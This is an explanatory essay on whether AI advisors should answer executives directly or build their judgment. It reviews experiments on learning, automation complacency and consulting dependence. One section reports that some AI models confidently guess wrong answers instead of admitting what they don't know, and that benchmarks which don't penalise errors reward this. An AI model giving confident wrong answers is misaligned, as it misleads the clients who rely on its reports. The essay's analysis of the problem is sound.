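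The immediate gain equals 0.27 standard deviations, a measure that lets researchers compare tests with different scoring. According to Contractor and Reyes, the typical educational program tested in randomized trials produces a gain of about 0.10. They also collected estimates from 13 other randomized experiments on AI and learning, which showed an average gain of 0.18. The results varied widely and included a loss among high school students who practiced math with GPT-4. Some of the gains came from AI tutors built for teaching or from lessons led by a teacher, so the average does not describe what happens when people simply use a chatbot.

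This trial improves on the fractions trials by using ordinary AI tools roughly as students use them for coursework and by testing people again after a week. The evidence is not conclusive, because the first test had only five questions and students with AI access broke the rules on it somewhat more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the rule-breaking accounts for at most a modest share of the gain.

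The conflict with Liu and colleagues' results may come from which work the AI replaced. In the fractions trials, the AI could solve the practice problems, and the final test was to solve more of them. At Middlebury, the AI could write some of the essay, but the tests measured what students knew about the topic. Students with AI handed over some of the writing and used the time to study, spending 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information.

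How students used AI mattered here too. Using chat records, Contractor and Reyes classified about half of the AI users as mainly using it to support their own work, for example by having it explain a concept, and about a third as having it do the work. The first group's test gains lasted the week. The second group handed in better essays at the first session, but lost this advantage once they had to write alone. Students were not randomly assigned to these groups either, although the overall gain from AI access comes from a randomized comparison.

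### Two experiments with logic puzzles

Two experiments from a group at the University of California, Irvine, fall between these results. Participants used a set of clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with optional help, and then alone again. The "AI" was a simple program that revealed some objects' correct positions in exchange for a small part of the participant's score. It was always right, so participants' caution about errors would not affect the results.

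Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave 132 people working on a puzzle either no help, weak help that revealed one object at a time, or strong help that revealed three. Strong help improved people's results while they had it and, on average, caused no detectable harm afterward. People with weak help did no better at the time and slightly worse later, though the later difference could be chance. Weak help may have interrupted people's thinking without making the puzzle much easier.

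The average for strong help combines two groups with different results. People who were good at the puzzles from the start tended to try for longer before asking for help, and did well afterward. Those who were worse asked sooner and more often, and the final gap between the two groups was wider than it was among people who had no help. Similarly, in the trial of Kenyan business owners, an AI mentor helped the stronger businesses and hurt the weaker ones.

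Wu, Yao and colleagues also compared the 24 heaviest users of help with people who had started out equally good but never asked for any. When they worked alone again, the heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for the others, and took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. Matching people by their starting scores makes the comparison fairer, but someone who learned slowly would both ask for more help and finish with a lower score, even if the help did no harm.

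The follow-up study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of this problem by randomly varying the price of help. Its 124 participants had no help, expensive help or cheap help. Those offered cheap help asked for it about twice as often as those offered expensive help. All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly, by 1.95 a minute without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The evidence for a real difference between the groups is weak, because chance could fairly easily produce one that size.

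Nobody in the cheap-help group lost a skill. On average they got better at the puzzles, but more slowly, so at most they partly failed to learn. Wu, Belem and colleagues also found that the share of time people spent thinking before they asked for help slightly predicted how much they improved, while the number of requests did not. If this also holds for advice, how often managers consult an advisor may matter less than whether they have tried to answer the question first.

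### A month of judging the news

All of these trials except the one at Middlebury took place in a single sitting. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for four weeks and used a task that was more like taking advice than solving fractions is. Participants decided whether a news headline and picture were real or fake, then discussed their choice with a chatbot that gave evidence and tried to change their minds if they were wrong. At the end of each session, they judged new items alone.

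The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Nearly all the decline was in spotting fakes.

The scores from the start of each session suggest that this was a more temporary effect than a loss of skill. Before people had talked to the chatbot that day, their accuracy in week 4 was only 6.8 points lower than in the first session, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had become worse at spotting fakes, they should have been clearly worse at the start of a session too. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been tired or have got used to the chatbot's help a few minutes earlier. The study also had no group that worked without AI, and only 67 of the 105 people who signed up remained in the analysis.

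The more secure finding is that users got no better at judging items by themselves, even though the chatbot repeatedly explained over three sessions why particular items were real or fake. About a quarter of them started out doubtful but still ended up saying that the chatbot had taught them something. Clients who say that an advisor's explanations are making them wiser may be similarly mistaken.

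### From fractions to strategy

Fractions and logic puzzles offer practice and quick feedback that strategic decisions lack. In the second fractions trial, the control group got 11 practice problems in a few minutes and could learn from every mistake. If the grocery chain's managers take the advisor's answer about delivery, they miss one lesson that may not have taught them much.

This makes the trials weaker evidence against direct answers than they first appear. The chain's break-even rule assumed that practice would raise its managers' chance of being right by 15 percentage points. In the better of the two fractions trials the gap was 6 points, and people probably improve at fractions much faster than at strategy. If the managers also gained only 6 points, and needed their own judgment in 5% of decisions, a $1,200 afternoon of practice would pay for itself only on decisions worth more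 than $400,000, instead of $160,000. The $4 million delivery decision would still easily justify one afternoon, but would only just break even if the managers needed ten to stay in practice.

On the other hand, slow feedback would make a loss of strategic skill much harder to notice. The accounting firm discovered its problem when the software was gone and the accountants couldn't do the work. If the chain lost its advisor, its managers could still meet and decide about delivery, but they would have no sign at the time that they were deciding worse than they used to.

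The loss of persistence is also hard to generalize to chief executives. Participants could skip a fraction problem without consequence, but an executive has to make a decision about a five-year contract. The executive can still avoid thinking it through by asking an advisor, and will keep access to that advisor, as the participants did not.

Executives are more like the Middlebury students in that they often have to learn about an unfamiliar subject quickly before a rare decision. An AI that answers their questions could leave them better informed than a stack of reports would. The chain's managers could spend an afternoon asking why deliveries cost more in spread-out towns, and might still remember the answer a week later. It is hard to judge well whether to build a delivery service without knowing how delivery works, though that knowledge alone is not enough.

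The findings apply best to the smaller skills that strategy depends on. The chain's planners often forecast sales for new stores, estimate costs and compare leases, and they find out within months how accurate they were. This work resembles fixed-asset accounting, which people also learn by doing and can easily hand over to software. It also resembles identifying what could go wrong in an audit, which takes more judgment than fractions do. A chain could keep its executives' strategic judgment and still lose the people who can tell them what a new store is likely to earn.

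Junior staff are probably most at risk, because the evidence that relying on advice stops people from learning a skill is stronger than the evidence that it erodes a skill they already have. An analyst who takes every forecast from the advisor may do excellent work from the first week, but could be running the planning team in ten years without ever having made a forecast alone.

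## Whether clients still notice when the advice is wrong

An analyst who has never made a forecast alone will have trouble telling when the advisor's forecast is wrong. Clients also have to look for mistakes, and people who could easily find one often don't look when the advice is usually right. Supporters of direct answers expect clients to keep watching for errors after handing over the analysis, but supporters of judgment-building advice doubt that anyone does so for long.

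### Why people stop checking

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain automation complacency as a matter of attention. It appears when people are doing several things at once and checking an automated system competes with their own tasks. After fifty sound cost estimates, the grocery chain's finance director might skip checking the next one to settle a supplier dispute by evening.

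Fifty good estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, though. An advisor that is wrong 5% of the time still has about an 8% chance of getting fifty in a row right.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They also reviewed a closely related problem, automation bias, in which people overlook whatever the system fails to flag or act on its wrong advice. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. A board therefore can't expect to solve the problem by telling managers to be careful or by having several of them read the same report.

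The review came out long before generative AI, and much of the research behind it involved people monitoring machines, such as pilots watching cockpit displays. Reading a report about a delivery service is different work. If divided attention is the main cause of complacency, setting aside an afternoon for one decision might also reduce it, though busy managers can seldom do that.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

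Checking less can also be a sensible choice. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to show how better advice can then lead to worse decisions. Suppose that checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort worth a tenth as much as a right decision. It then makes sense to check only advice that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A manager will check an advisor that is wrong 12% of the time and make no mistakes, but won't check one that is wrong 8% of the time and will accept all its mistakes.

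The manager is slightly better off with the second advisor, because the saved effort outweighs the losses from mistakes. But if the manager does the checking and the company bears the losses, the company is worse off.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at math to interview. The applications described real people from an international survey that had tested their math, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they knew which they had. After twelve practice applications with feedback, the recruiters judged the remaining 32 without feedback, for a bonus of up to $20 based on accuracy.

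| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI clearly spent less time on each application than those with the weaker one, but they opened about as many parts of each application. They may have seen about as much information but thought about it less.

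The evidence that recruiters with the stronger AI also made worse decisions is weak. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua bases the claim that the weaker AI led to better results on a second measure, which gave more credit for correct decisions made with confidence. Even on that measure, the difference was borderline statistically significant.

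Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. The instructions for the two AIs differed in several small ways besides the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some," so it is unclear which words made them more careful. Collins also quotes a popular book's claim that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with none, which the figures do not support.

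His main objection supports giving direct answers. The better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters who used it were right only about 74% of the time. Even if they caught none of its mistakes, they must have rejected at least 12% of its correct recommendations. The company would have made better decisions by using the AI alone than by getting the recruiters to pay more attention.

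Experience did not solve this problem. Recruiters who said they had a lot of experience benefited more than less experienced ones from the weaker AI, but less from the nearly perfect AI because they were more inclined to trust themselves over it. Experienced clients may likewise catch a mediocre advisor's mistakes but also overrule good advice from an excellent one.

### Consultants with a misleading case

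Dell'Acqua also worked on a larger experiment at the consulting firm BCG, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (published in *Organization Science*). The experiment took place in 2023 and used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. About half of the 758 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as dividing up the market and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 worked faster, finished more tasks and got grades about 30% higher than those without it.

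The other 373 consultants got a problem that the researchers and BCG had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands could grow the most. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in interviews with company insiders changed the answer.

Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had some training in how to write instructions for it. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the training clearly didn't protect people. It taught them to use the AI well, which is different from learning when to doubt it. The trained group also spent the least time on the problem, averaging 26 minutes compared with 38 for consultants without AI.

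Most of the consultants who worked alone found the answer, so they generally had the skill they needed. Having the AI made some consultants less likely to use that skill. This is stronger evidence of complacency than comes from studies in which people accept wrong answers about something they don't understand.

The wrong recommendations were also hard for readers to recognize. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated each recommendation on a ten-point scale for how clear and persuasive it was. Wrong recommendations from consultants with AI scored about 7, compared with about 6 for right recommendations from consultants without it. The first figure is rough because it comes from only 105 consultants. Still, a chief executive who chose between reports by how well they were argued could easily have picked the wrong brand.

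The experiment does not show how often AI advice is wrong, because the researchers picked the problem for its difficulty. It was only one problem, the consultants were early in their careers, and a current model might well notice what GPT-4 missed in the interviews. But consultants may still behave the same way with newer models. GPT-4 had been excellent at work that looked about as hard, so the consultants in the experiment had little reason to suspect that this case was different.

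### Executives and a share price

Neither experiment involved senior executives. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment with almost 300 executives and managers. Participants looked at recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and predicted what the price would be in a month. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the other half discussed the stock with each other.

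The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and they made worse forecasts than those who talked to peers. Talking to peers made executives more cautious. Parra-Moyano and colleagues think ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers reassured people, while peers supplied some useful skepticism. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from ChatGPT making forecasts worse and how much from peer discussion making them better.

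The experiment tested one stock over one month. Hundreds of people took part, but they were all forecasting the same stock's price, so one fall in that price could make all the optimistic forecasts wrong. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply instead, the optimists might have made the better forecasts. The rise in confidence is more informative because it doesn't depend on what the stock did later. An executive who feels more certain after talking to a chatbot has less reason to look for a mistake.

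A grocery chain could learn from the peer group even if the forecasts prove little. If its managers each consult the same advisor privately, they may arrive at the meeting already confident and in agreement. Anyone who thought the rural figures looked wrong would then have to argue with everyone else.

### How many errors get through

Nobody has measured what share of an advisor's mistakes executives catch, even though most of those in Charter's survey said they usually fact-check AI output. But a simple calculation shows why the two sides can agree about complacency and still disagree about what to do. If an advisor is wrong in a share e of its recommendations and the client catches a share k of the mistakes, the share of wrong recommendations that get through is

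e × (1 − k).

| | Advisor's error rate (e) | Share of errors the client catches (k) | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker advisor | 20% | 60% | 8% |
| Better advisor, equally careful client | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| Better advisor, complacent client | 5% | 20% | 4% |

These figures are invented, but both catch rates are believable. In the BCG experiment, 60% to 71% of the consultants using GPT-4 avoided its mistake. In the Wharton study of "cognitive surrender," participants rejected only 20% of the AI's wrong answers. But the studies used different people and tasks, and neither shows how far one person's catch rate falls as an advisor improves.

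Supporters of direct answers compare the first row with the third. Switching to the better advisor cuts errors from 8% to 4%, even though the client has become complacent. If the client stopped checking altogether, the rate would still be only 5%.

Supporters of judgment-building advice compare the second row with the third and point out that the client accepted a 4% error rate when it could have had 2%. They need to claim only that checking the new advisor's work is still useful, not that the old advisor was better.

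A smaller improvement could leave the client worse off. If the new advisor is wrong 10% of the time and the client now catches only 10% of its mistakes, 9% of its advice will be wrong and go unnoticed, compared with 8% for the weaker advisor. Clients are sure to be no worse off, however few mistakes they catch, only if the new advisor's own error rate is below 8%. A vendor's claim to have halved its advisor's error rate therefore doesn't show that fewer mistakes will get past the client.

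Like the break-even rule, this calculation assumes that careful clients never reject good advice. With an advisor that is wrong 5% of the time, catching 60% of its mistakes prevents errors in 3% of decisions. If each wrongly rejected recommendation leads to a bad decision, a client who rejects slightly more than 3% of the good recommendations loses everything gained by checking. The recruiters with the better AI rejected at least 12% of the good recommendations. However, a suspicious client can check the advice before rejecting it. The chain's finance director could ask for the calculation behind a strange figure, or get a second estimate, and accept the advice if it holds up.

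### Rare, large and shared errors

Averages like these are most useful when a client makes many similar decisions of about the same size. Over 1,000 such decisions, a careful client of the weaker advisor catches 120 mistakes and misses 80, while a complacent client of the better advisor catches 10 and misses 40. If a typical mistake costs $10,000, switching to the better advisor saves $400,000, and worrying about complacency would not be worth the client's time.

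If clients catch only 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, a management team that asks for advice on ten decisions a year would catch one about every ten years. Most of its members might never have seen the advisor fail, and they would find it hard to justify spending money on checks. They would also have little practice at finding mistakes when a serious one came.

The size of the remaining mistakes matters as much as their number. If the 40 that get through cost an average of $30,000 each, the total loss is $1.2 million, compared with $800,000 for the weaker advisor's 80 mistakes at $10,000 each. This could happen if a better advisor avoids routine mistakes but still fails in unusual situations, where important information is missing or misleading. The remaining mistakes could also be smaller. Dell'Acqua told recruiters that the AIs' mistakes involved applicants who were close calls, and a company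 loses little by interviewing someone who falls just short of the standard.

Mistakes can also happen all at once. Suppose the chain uses one advisor to estimate delivery costs for its sixty stores, and a 4% error rate remains after checking. If the mistakes are independent, two or three stores will get bad estimates. If the advisor uses the same method everywhere, there may instead be a 4% chance that all sixty estimates are wrong. The average number of bad estimates is the same, but a chain can survive two loss-making delivery routes more easily than sixty. The same applies when rival chains in a region share an advisor.

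Even a small improvement in catching mistakes can be valuable for a single large decision. If an afternoon of checking raised the catch rate from 20% to 60%, the chance of a bad decision would fall from 4% to 2%. That reduction is worth $80,000 on the $4 million delivery decision, far more than the $1,200 cost of the managers' time, but only $200 on a $10,000 lease. The delivery decision is worth checking unless the managers reject good advice almost as often as they catch bad advice.

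### Whether AI models guess when they don't know

Clients would need less vigilance if advisors reliably pointed out what they didn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including business and law. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. Many other tests don't penalize wrong answers, so developers have a reason to build models that always guess.

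The firm also reports a "hallucination rate." Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 59% therefore means that when the model failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

By this measure, models differed widely in fall 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had 59%. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second in factual knowledge, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can rank high in factual knowledge and still guess often when it lacks the answer.

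Claude Fable 5.1, the previous version of Fable, answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrong, and left most of the rest unanswered. A client who can easily spot false statements might prefer Fable 5.1 because it answers more questions correctly, but a client who believes whatever the advisor produces would probably be safer with Gemini 4 Carbon.

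Suppose an advisor doesn't know the relevant fact for 10% of the questions it gets. If it answers 4% of those wrongly, then 0.4% of all questions get a wrong answer before the client checks anything. If it answers 59% of them wrongly, the figure is 5.9%. That difference is larger than the gain from a careful client in the earlier calculation, and it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, which is a good reason to consider advisors that abstain when they are unsure.

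These rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy for the models, so the later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not necessarily mean OpenAI's models have become worse.

The test measures what models know without looking anything up, so an advisor that can search the web and the chain's own files will be missing fewer facts than these figures suggest. But it can still draw the wrong conclusion when it has all the facts, and a low hallucination rate on factual questions does not show that it will recognize the mistake. In the BCG case, GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand even though the interviews it received contained the details it needed.

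## What management consultancy shows about dependence

Most of the experiments on AI advice lasted an hour or less, but an organization may take years to become dependent on an advisor. Management consulting is the closest thing to a long-term trial, because organizations have bought it for decades. Researchers have followed hospitals that kept hiring consultants without becoming more efficient, and factories that were still better run nine years after a consulting project began.

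### The charge that consultants hollow out their clients

*The Big Con* (Mazzucato and Collington, 2023) argues that heavy use of consultants leaves governments and companies less capable, because they miss what they would have learned by doing the work themselves.

Interviewed by Green in *How Consultants Mangle Government*, Mazzucato describes a cycle much like the one at the accounting firm whose staff forgot how to do fixed-asset accounting. A government that believes it is bad at something stops investing in its own staff and pays consultants to do the work. The consultants learn from doing it, so the government is less capable next time and needs them more.

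Consultants can also help start the circle of dependence. When Mazzucato was advising Italy's government on its recovery from Covid-19, she at one point found 13 people from McKinsey in the room, working for free. Mazzucato and Collington call this "lowballing," and it leaves the firm well placed to win paid work later. Collington adds that governments chose to rely on consultants, so the consultants are not solely to blame.

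Mazzucato and Collington's interviews and many examples show that a client can lose its expertise this way, but not how often this happens. Failed contracts are also more likely than successful ones to become examples. To find out what usually happens, researchers need data on many clients over several years.

### Hospitals that kept hiring consultants

The best data of this kind on public bodies come from England's National Health Service (NHS). Andrew Sturdy, Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied 120 trusts, the public bodies that run its hospitals, over four years from 2009. Each trust spent an average of £1.2 million a year on consultants, about the combined salaries of 20 managers.

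The University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS* reports that trusts spending more on consultants tended to be less efficient, and that patients rated their care no better. However, a third of the trusts in the top quarter for consultant use became moderately more efficient.

The size of the loss is unclear, though the finding that there was a loss is more secure. The university puts it at about £10,600 a year for each trust, on top of the fees. In an article about their research, Sturdy and Kirkpatrick write that trusts became 3.5% to 8% less efficient, depending on the measure. For a hospital trust with thousands of staff, 3.5% of annual costs would be millions of pounds, so these figures can't both be measures of the same loss.

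*The management consultancy effect* (2021), a second paper from the same team, found that trusts that had spent heavily on consultants tended to keep spending heavily, even when they had not become more efficient. The researchers call this "demand inflation," meaning that using consultants increases demand for more consulting. According to PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?*, the heaviest users were not the worst-performing trusts, and they employed relatively more managers than other trusts. They were therefore probably not hiring consultants to make up for a shortage of managers.

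The Management Consultancies Association, which represents British consulting firms, rejected the method and the conclusions. Its chief executive, Tamzen Isacsson, objected that the researchers used crude national statistics, interviewed no clients and did not focus on improvements in the quality of care. Isacsson also argued that trusts in trouble may hire more consultants because they need more help, in which case the consultants did not cause the trouble.

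The researchers had partly addressed the last objection. They checked whether consulting spending in earlier years predicted later inefficiency, and concluded that inefficiency was not what led trusts to hire consultants. But a trust might hire consultants this year because it expects an expensive merger next year, and the consultants would then wrongly appear to have raised its costs. The objection about quality is also partly fair, because patients' ratings cover only part of what a hospital does.

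Even if the researchers are right about efficiency, repeated spending does not show that trusts had become unable to manage without consultants. A trust might also pay fees for several years because it had a long computer project or a chief executive who liked using consultants.

Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, in *Beyond hollowing out* (2023), looked for a loss of capacity more directly. They used six years of data, covering about 125 trusts a year, and found no sign that spending more on consultants led a trust to employ fewer managers. Trusts with more managers tended to spend more on consultants, although the evidence for this was statistically borderline in their main analysis. The researchers suggest that managers use consultants to add to their own expertise and influence, and sometimes as scapegoats for unpopular decisions.

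This is good evidence that consultants don't replace managers, but weak evidence about whether managers keep their skills. A trust whose consultants wrote every plan could employ as many managers as before and look unharmed. The accounting firm, too, still had its accountants when it discovered that they couldn't do the work. The hospital studies are therefore better evidence that buying advice can become a habit than that clients lose their abilities.

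### Belgian companies that hired consultants briefly

Private companies seem to use strategy consultants differently. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) used Belgian tax records of payments between companies to identify the clients of ten large strategy consultancies from 2002 to 2023. It counted an engagement as continuing as long as the client spent at least €50,000 a year. More than 70% of the engagements lasted a year or less, and the average was 1.6 years.

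They then compared companies whose consulting bill suddenly rose to at least three times its recent average with similar companies that had no such jump. Over the next five years, the clients' labor productivity, or value added per worker, was 3.6% higher on average than it would otherwise have been. Wages rose by 2.7%. Profitability did not improve, and may have fallen slightly at first.

The comparison is careful, but companies were not randomly assigned to hire consultants. A new chief executive might bring in consultants and also make other changes that raise productivity. The comparison also includes only companies that published accounts for four years after the jump in spending, so it leaves out any that hired consultants and soon went bankrupt. Rohrbeck and Kum's study of foresight had a similar gap.

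Short engagements are evidence against constant reliance, but a company can depend on consultants it hires only occasionally. Suppose the grocery chain hired a strategy firm for its delivery decision, did without one for a year, and then hired another to plan its store closures. The records would show two short engagements, even if the chain's managers had become unable to make any large decision without outside help.

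The productivity gain grew over the five years, so the clients probably kept something after the consultants left, but it may not have been a skill. Revenue held steady or grew while employment appeared to fall slightly, though that fall could be due to chance. A company can benefit for years from a reorganization that its managers could not design or repeat on their own.

In the Belgian data, companies that started out less productive gained more from consultants, but in the Kenyan trial the weaker businesses did worse with an AI mentor. The difference may come from the clients. Even a struggling Belgian company could pay consultants a large fee, while the Kenyan businesses were mostly small shops. Consultants also often help carry out their recommendations, whereas the Kenyan owners had to choose among the mentor's ideas and act on them alone.

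The Belgian and English results do not necessarily conflict, because Bijnens and colleagues left out government clients and the four big accounting firms, which also sell consulting, while the hospital data covered all kinds of consulting. The Belgian study also included a survey that suggests another reason for repeat business besides lost skill. Among 70 academics who study management and productivity, 64% agreed that consultants mainly help managers push through tough decisions they already wanted to make. So did 52% of the 37 current and former consultants surveyed. A manager who wants support for closing stores may therefore hire consultants each time without having lost any skill.

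### Indian factories nine years later

Randomized trials avoid many of these problems. For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to 17 textile companies near Mumbai that had taken part in a trial starting in 2008. The companies had about 270 employees each. Consultants from an international firm spent a month diagnosing problems at every factory in the trial, then recommended changes based on 38 standard practices, such as recording the type of each defect in the cloth. The consultants stayed at a randomly chosen group of companies for four more months to help managers adopt these practices.

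| | Practices in use before | Practices in use in 2011 | Practices in use in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Recommendations and four months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |

Both groups had received direct answers about what to change. Recommendations alone raised the use of the practices by 12 percentage points, while recommendations with help raised it by 35. The help included adapting each procedure to the factory until its own employees could carry it out. The researchers estimated that the changes raised profits by about $325,000 a year, more than the $250,000 that the consulting would normally have cost.

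By 2017, the factories that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. They still used a larger share of the practices than the other factories, by about 20 percentage points after adjusting for where each factory started. Bloom and colleagues estimate that labor productivity was 35% higher in the factories that had received help, but this figure is less certain because they inferred it from the number of looms per worker.

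Well over half of the dropped practices disappeared when a new plant manager took over. Others lapsed because the directors had less time for the factory. The company had learned less than it seemed to, because much of the new ability belonged to one person. If the grocery chain's finance director were the only one who understood delivery costs, the chain could lose that understanding when the director resigned.

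The companies that had received help also went on to use more consultants than the others. Bloom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the companies had found consulting useful, though it could also be a sign of dependence. The details fit their interpretation better. The later consultants were local firms that gave practical advice on matters such as fabrics, changing looms and marketing, and the factories still kept up many of the earlier practices by themselves. A company that had become helpless would more likely have paid someone to keep those practices going.

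These companies had also adopted more marketing practices, such as regularly analyzing their markets and prices, although the original consultants had not worked on marketing. Directors said they were trying to be more systematic in general. This may be a rare case of judgment built in one area improving another, but the later consultants may have recommended the marketing practices. All of these findings are tentative because the trial included only 17 companies.

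### Small companies in Mexico, Colombia and Peru

Consulting can also have lasting effects on much smaller companies. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, studied 432 Mexican businesses with an average of 14 full-time employees. They randomly chose 150 to be offered heavily subsidized consulting for four hours a week over a year, which would otherwise have cost about $12,000. The owner and the consultant spent a day diagnosing the business and then decided together what to work on, an approach close to Schein's process consultation. In six of the eight businesses the researchers described in detail, the work included defining what the business was for.

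After a year, the businesses that were offered consulting were more productive, but the evidence on profits was weaker. Social security records for the following five years show that they had 57% more employees on average than the control group. Only 80 of the 150 had accepted the offer, so the effect on those 80 would have to be even larger.

The effect is surprisingly large, and it may come from very few businesses. The researchers could find only 57% of the businesses in the records, and officials gave them averages for each group instead of figures for each business. By 2013, sizes varied far more in the consulting group, with a standard deviation of 90 employees compared with 20 in the control group. One business that had grown to about 800 employees could produce those numbers even if the other 88 had barely grown. The trial is therefore better evidence that consulting can help a small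 business than that it usually does.

*Training Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials of a cheaper kind of consulting, in which one consultant works with several companies at once. In Colombia, 159 auto parts makers took part. Consulting for groups of three to eight companies cost $10,000 per company, versus $30,000 for individual consulting, and improved management just as much. Eight to ten years after the consulting began, the companies in groups had sales and profits about 50% higher than those without consulting. The effects of individual consulting were smaller and less certain.

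In Peru, individual and group consulting each raised the sales of small businesses owned by women by about a third. Individual consulting worked best for larger businesses that were already better run, while owners in groups also learned from each other. This suggests that clients can learn as much with less of an expert's time if they can compare notes with other clients. An executive who consults an AI advisor alone would miss the chance to learn from other clients.

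### Why the Nigerian trial favors answers

The trial that best supports direct answers compared several ways of improving a small company's bookkeeping and marketing. Anderson and McKenzie recruited 753 Nigerian companies with 2 to 15 workers and randomly divided them into five groups of about 150. One group received nothing. The World Bank's *Teach a man to fish and maybe he’ll catch something*, an account of the trial by McKenzie, describes the others:

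| Help | What the company received | Approximate cost per company |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 25 hours online and 12 days of classes for the owner | $2,000 |
| Consulting | 88 hours of personal advice over six to nine months | $4,000 |
| Insourcing | A subsidy to hire an accounting or marketing worker | $2,000 |
| Outsourcing | A subsidy to pay an outside accounting or marketing specialist, typically for one day a week | $2,000 |

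Two years later, training had made no significant difference to how the companies handled finance and marketing, but the other three kinds of help had all led to clear improvements. Besides asking owners, the researchers looked at balance sheets and marketing materials, and people who didn't know which help a company had received rated its website and social media pages.

*Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (2022) reports that insourcing and outsourcing did at least as well as consulting and cost half as much. Outsourcing raised profits by about $98 a month, enough to repay its full cost in under two years.

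An owner who paid a specialist did not have to learn bookkeeping, and the business still did better than if the owner had taken classes, as the division-of-labor argument predicts. The companies also didn't become trapped. They kept at least a third of the specialists after the subsidies ended, and were more likely than before to buy other services. Some companies had evidently decided they could do without their specialists, and the rest may simply have found theirs worth the money.

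But strategy differs from bookkeeping and marketing. A company does its accounts every month, and an owner can see whether the books balance and whether a new web page brings in customers. The grocery chain would get no such regular sign that its delivery strategy was right. The specialists also worked on tasks the owner had already chosen to hand over, and they did not have to decide whether the company was in the right business.

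The classes, which did worse in the trial, were also a weak way to build judgment, because they taught a general curriculum without working through a decision that each owner faced. Consulting came closer to that and improved practices about as much as outsourcing did, but at twice the price. The trial was also smaller than planned, and its results for training are compatible with the modest benefit that other studies have found. McKenzie and colleagues combined the results of many trials and estimate that ordinary business training raises profits by about 11%. A typical course covers 20 or 30 practices, and owners improve one or two.

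Teaching fewer things does not reliably solve the problem. Some courses teach only simple rules of thumb, such as keeping household and business money in separate drawers. In Ecuador, four hours of this training raised small businesses' daily profits by about 8%, measured a year later. But trials in India, the Philippines, Ethiopia and Mozambique found little clear effect on sales or profits. In most of these trials, owners received the rules through recorded messages or an automated phone service. An AI advisor that sends managers an occasional rule like "our vans need more than three deliveries an hour" may not change much either.

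### Writing learning into the contract

Critics have long proposed requiring consultants to teach their clients. Sturdy writes that audit offices and parliamentary committees have repeatedly urged governments to insist that consultants pass on their knowledge, and cites the UK Cabinet Office's *Consultancy Playbook* as a recent example of guidance for public buyers. Mazzucato and Collington also want contracts to provide for learning and set an end date.

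A requirement like this is hard to enforce. A consultant can hold a training session on the last day, and both sides can report that knowledge has passed to the client even if nobody remembers it a month later. The client's staff may be too busy to attend, and the consultant has little reason to insist. Audit offices have had to repeat the advice, which suggests that many departments did not follow it.

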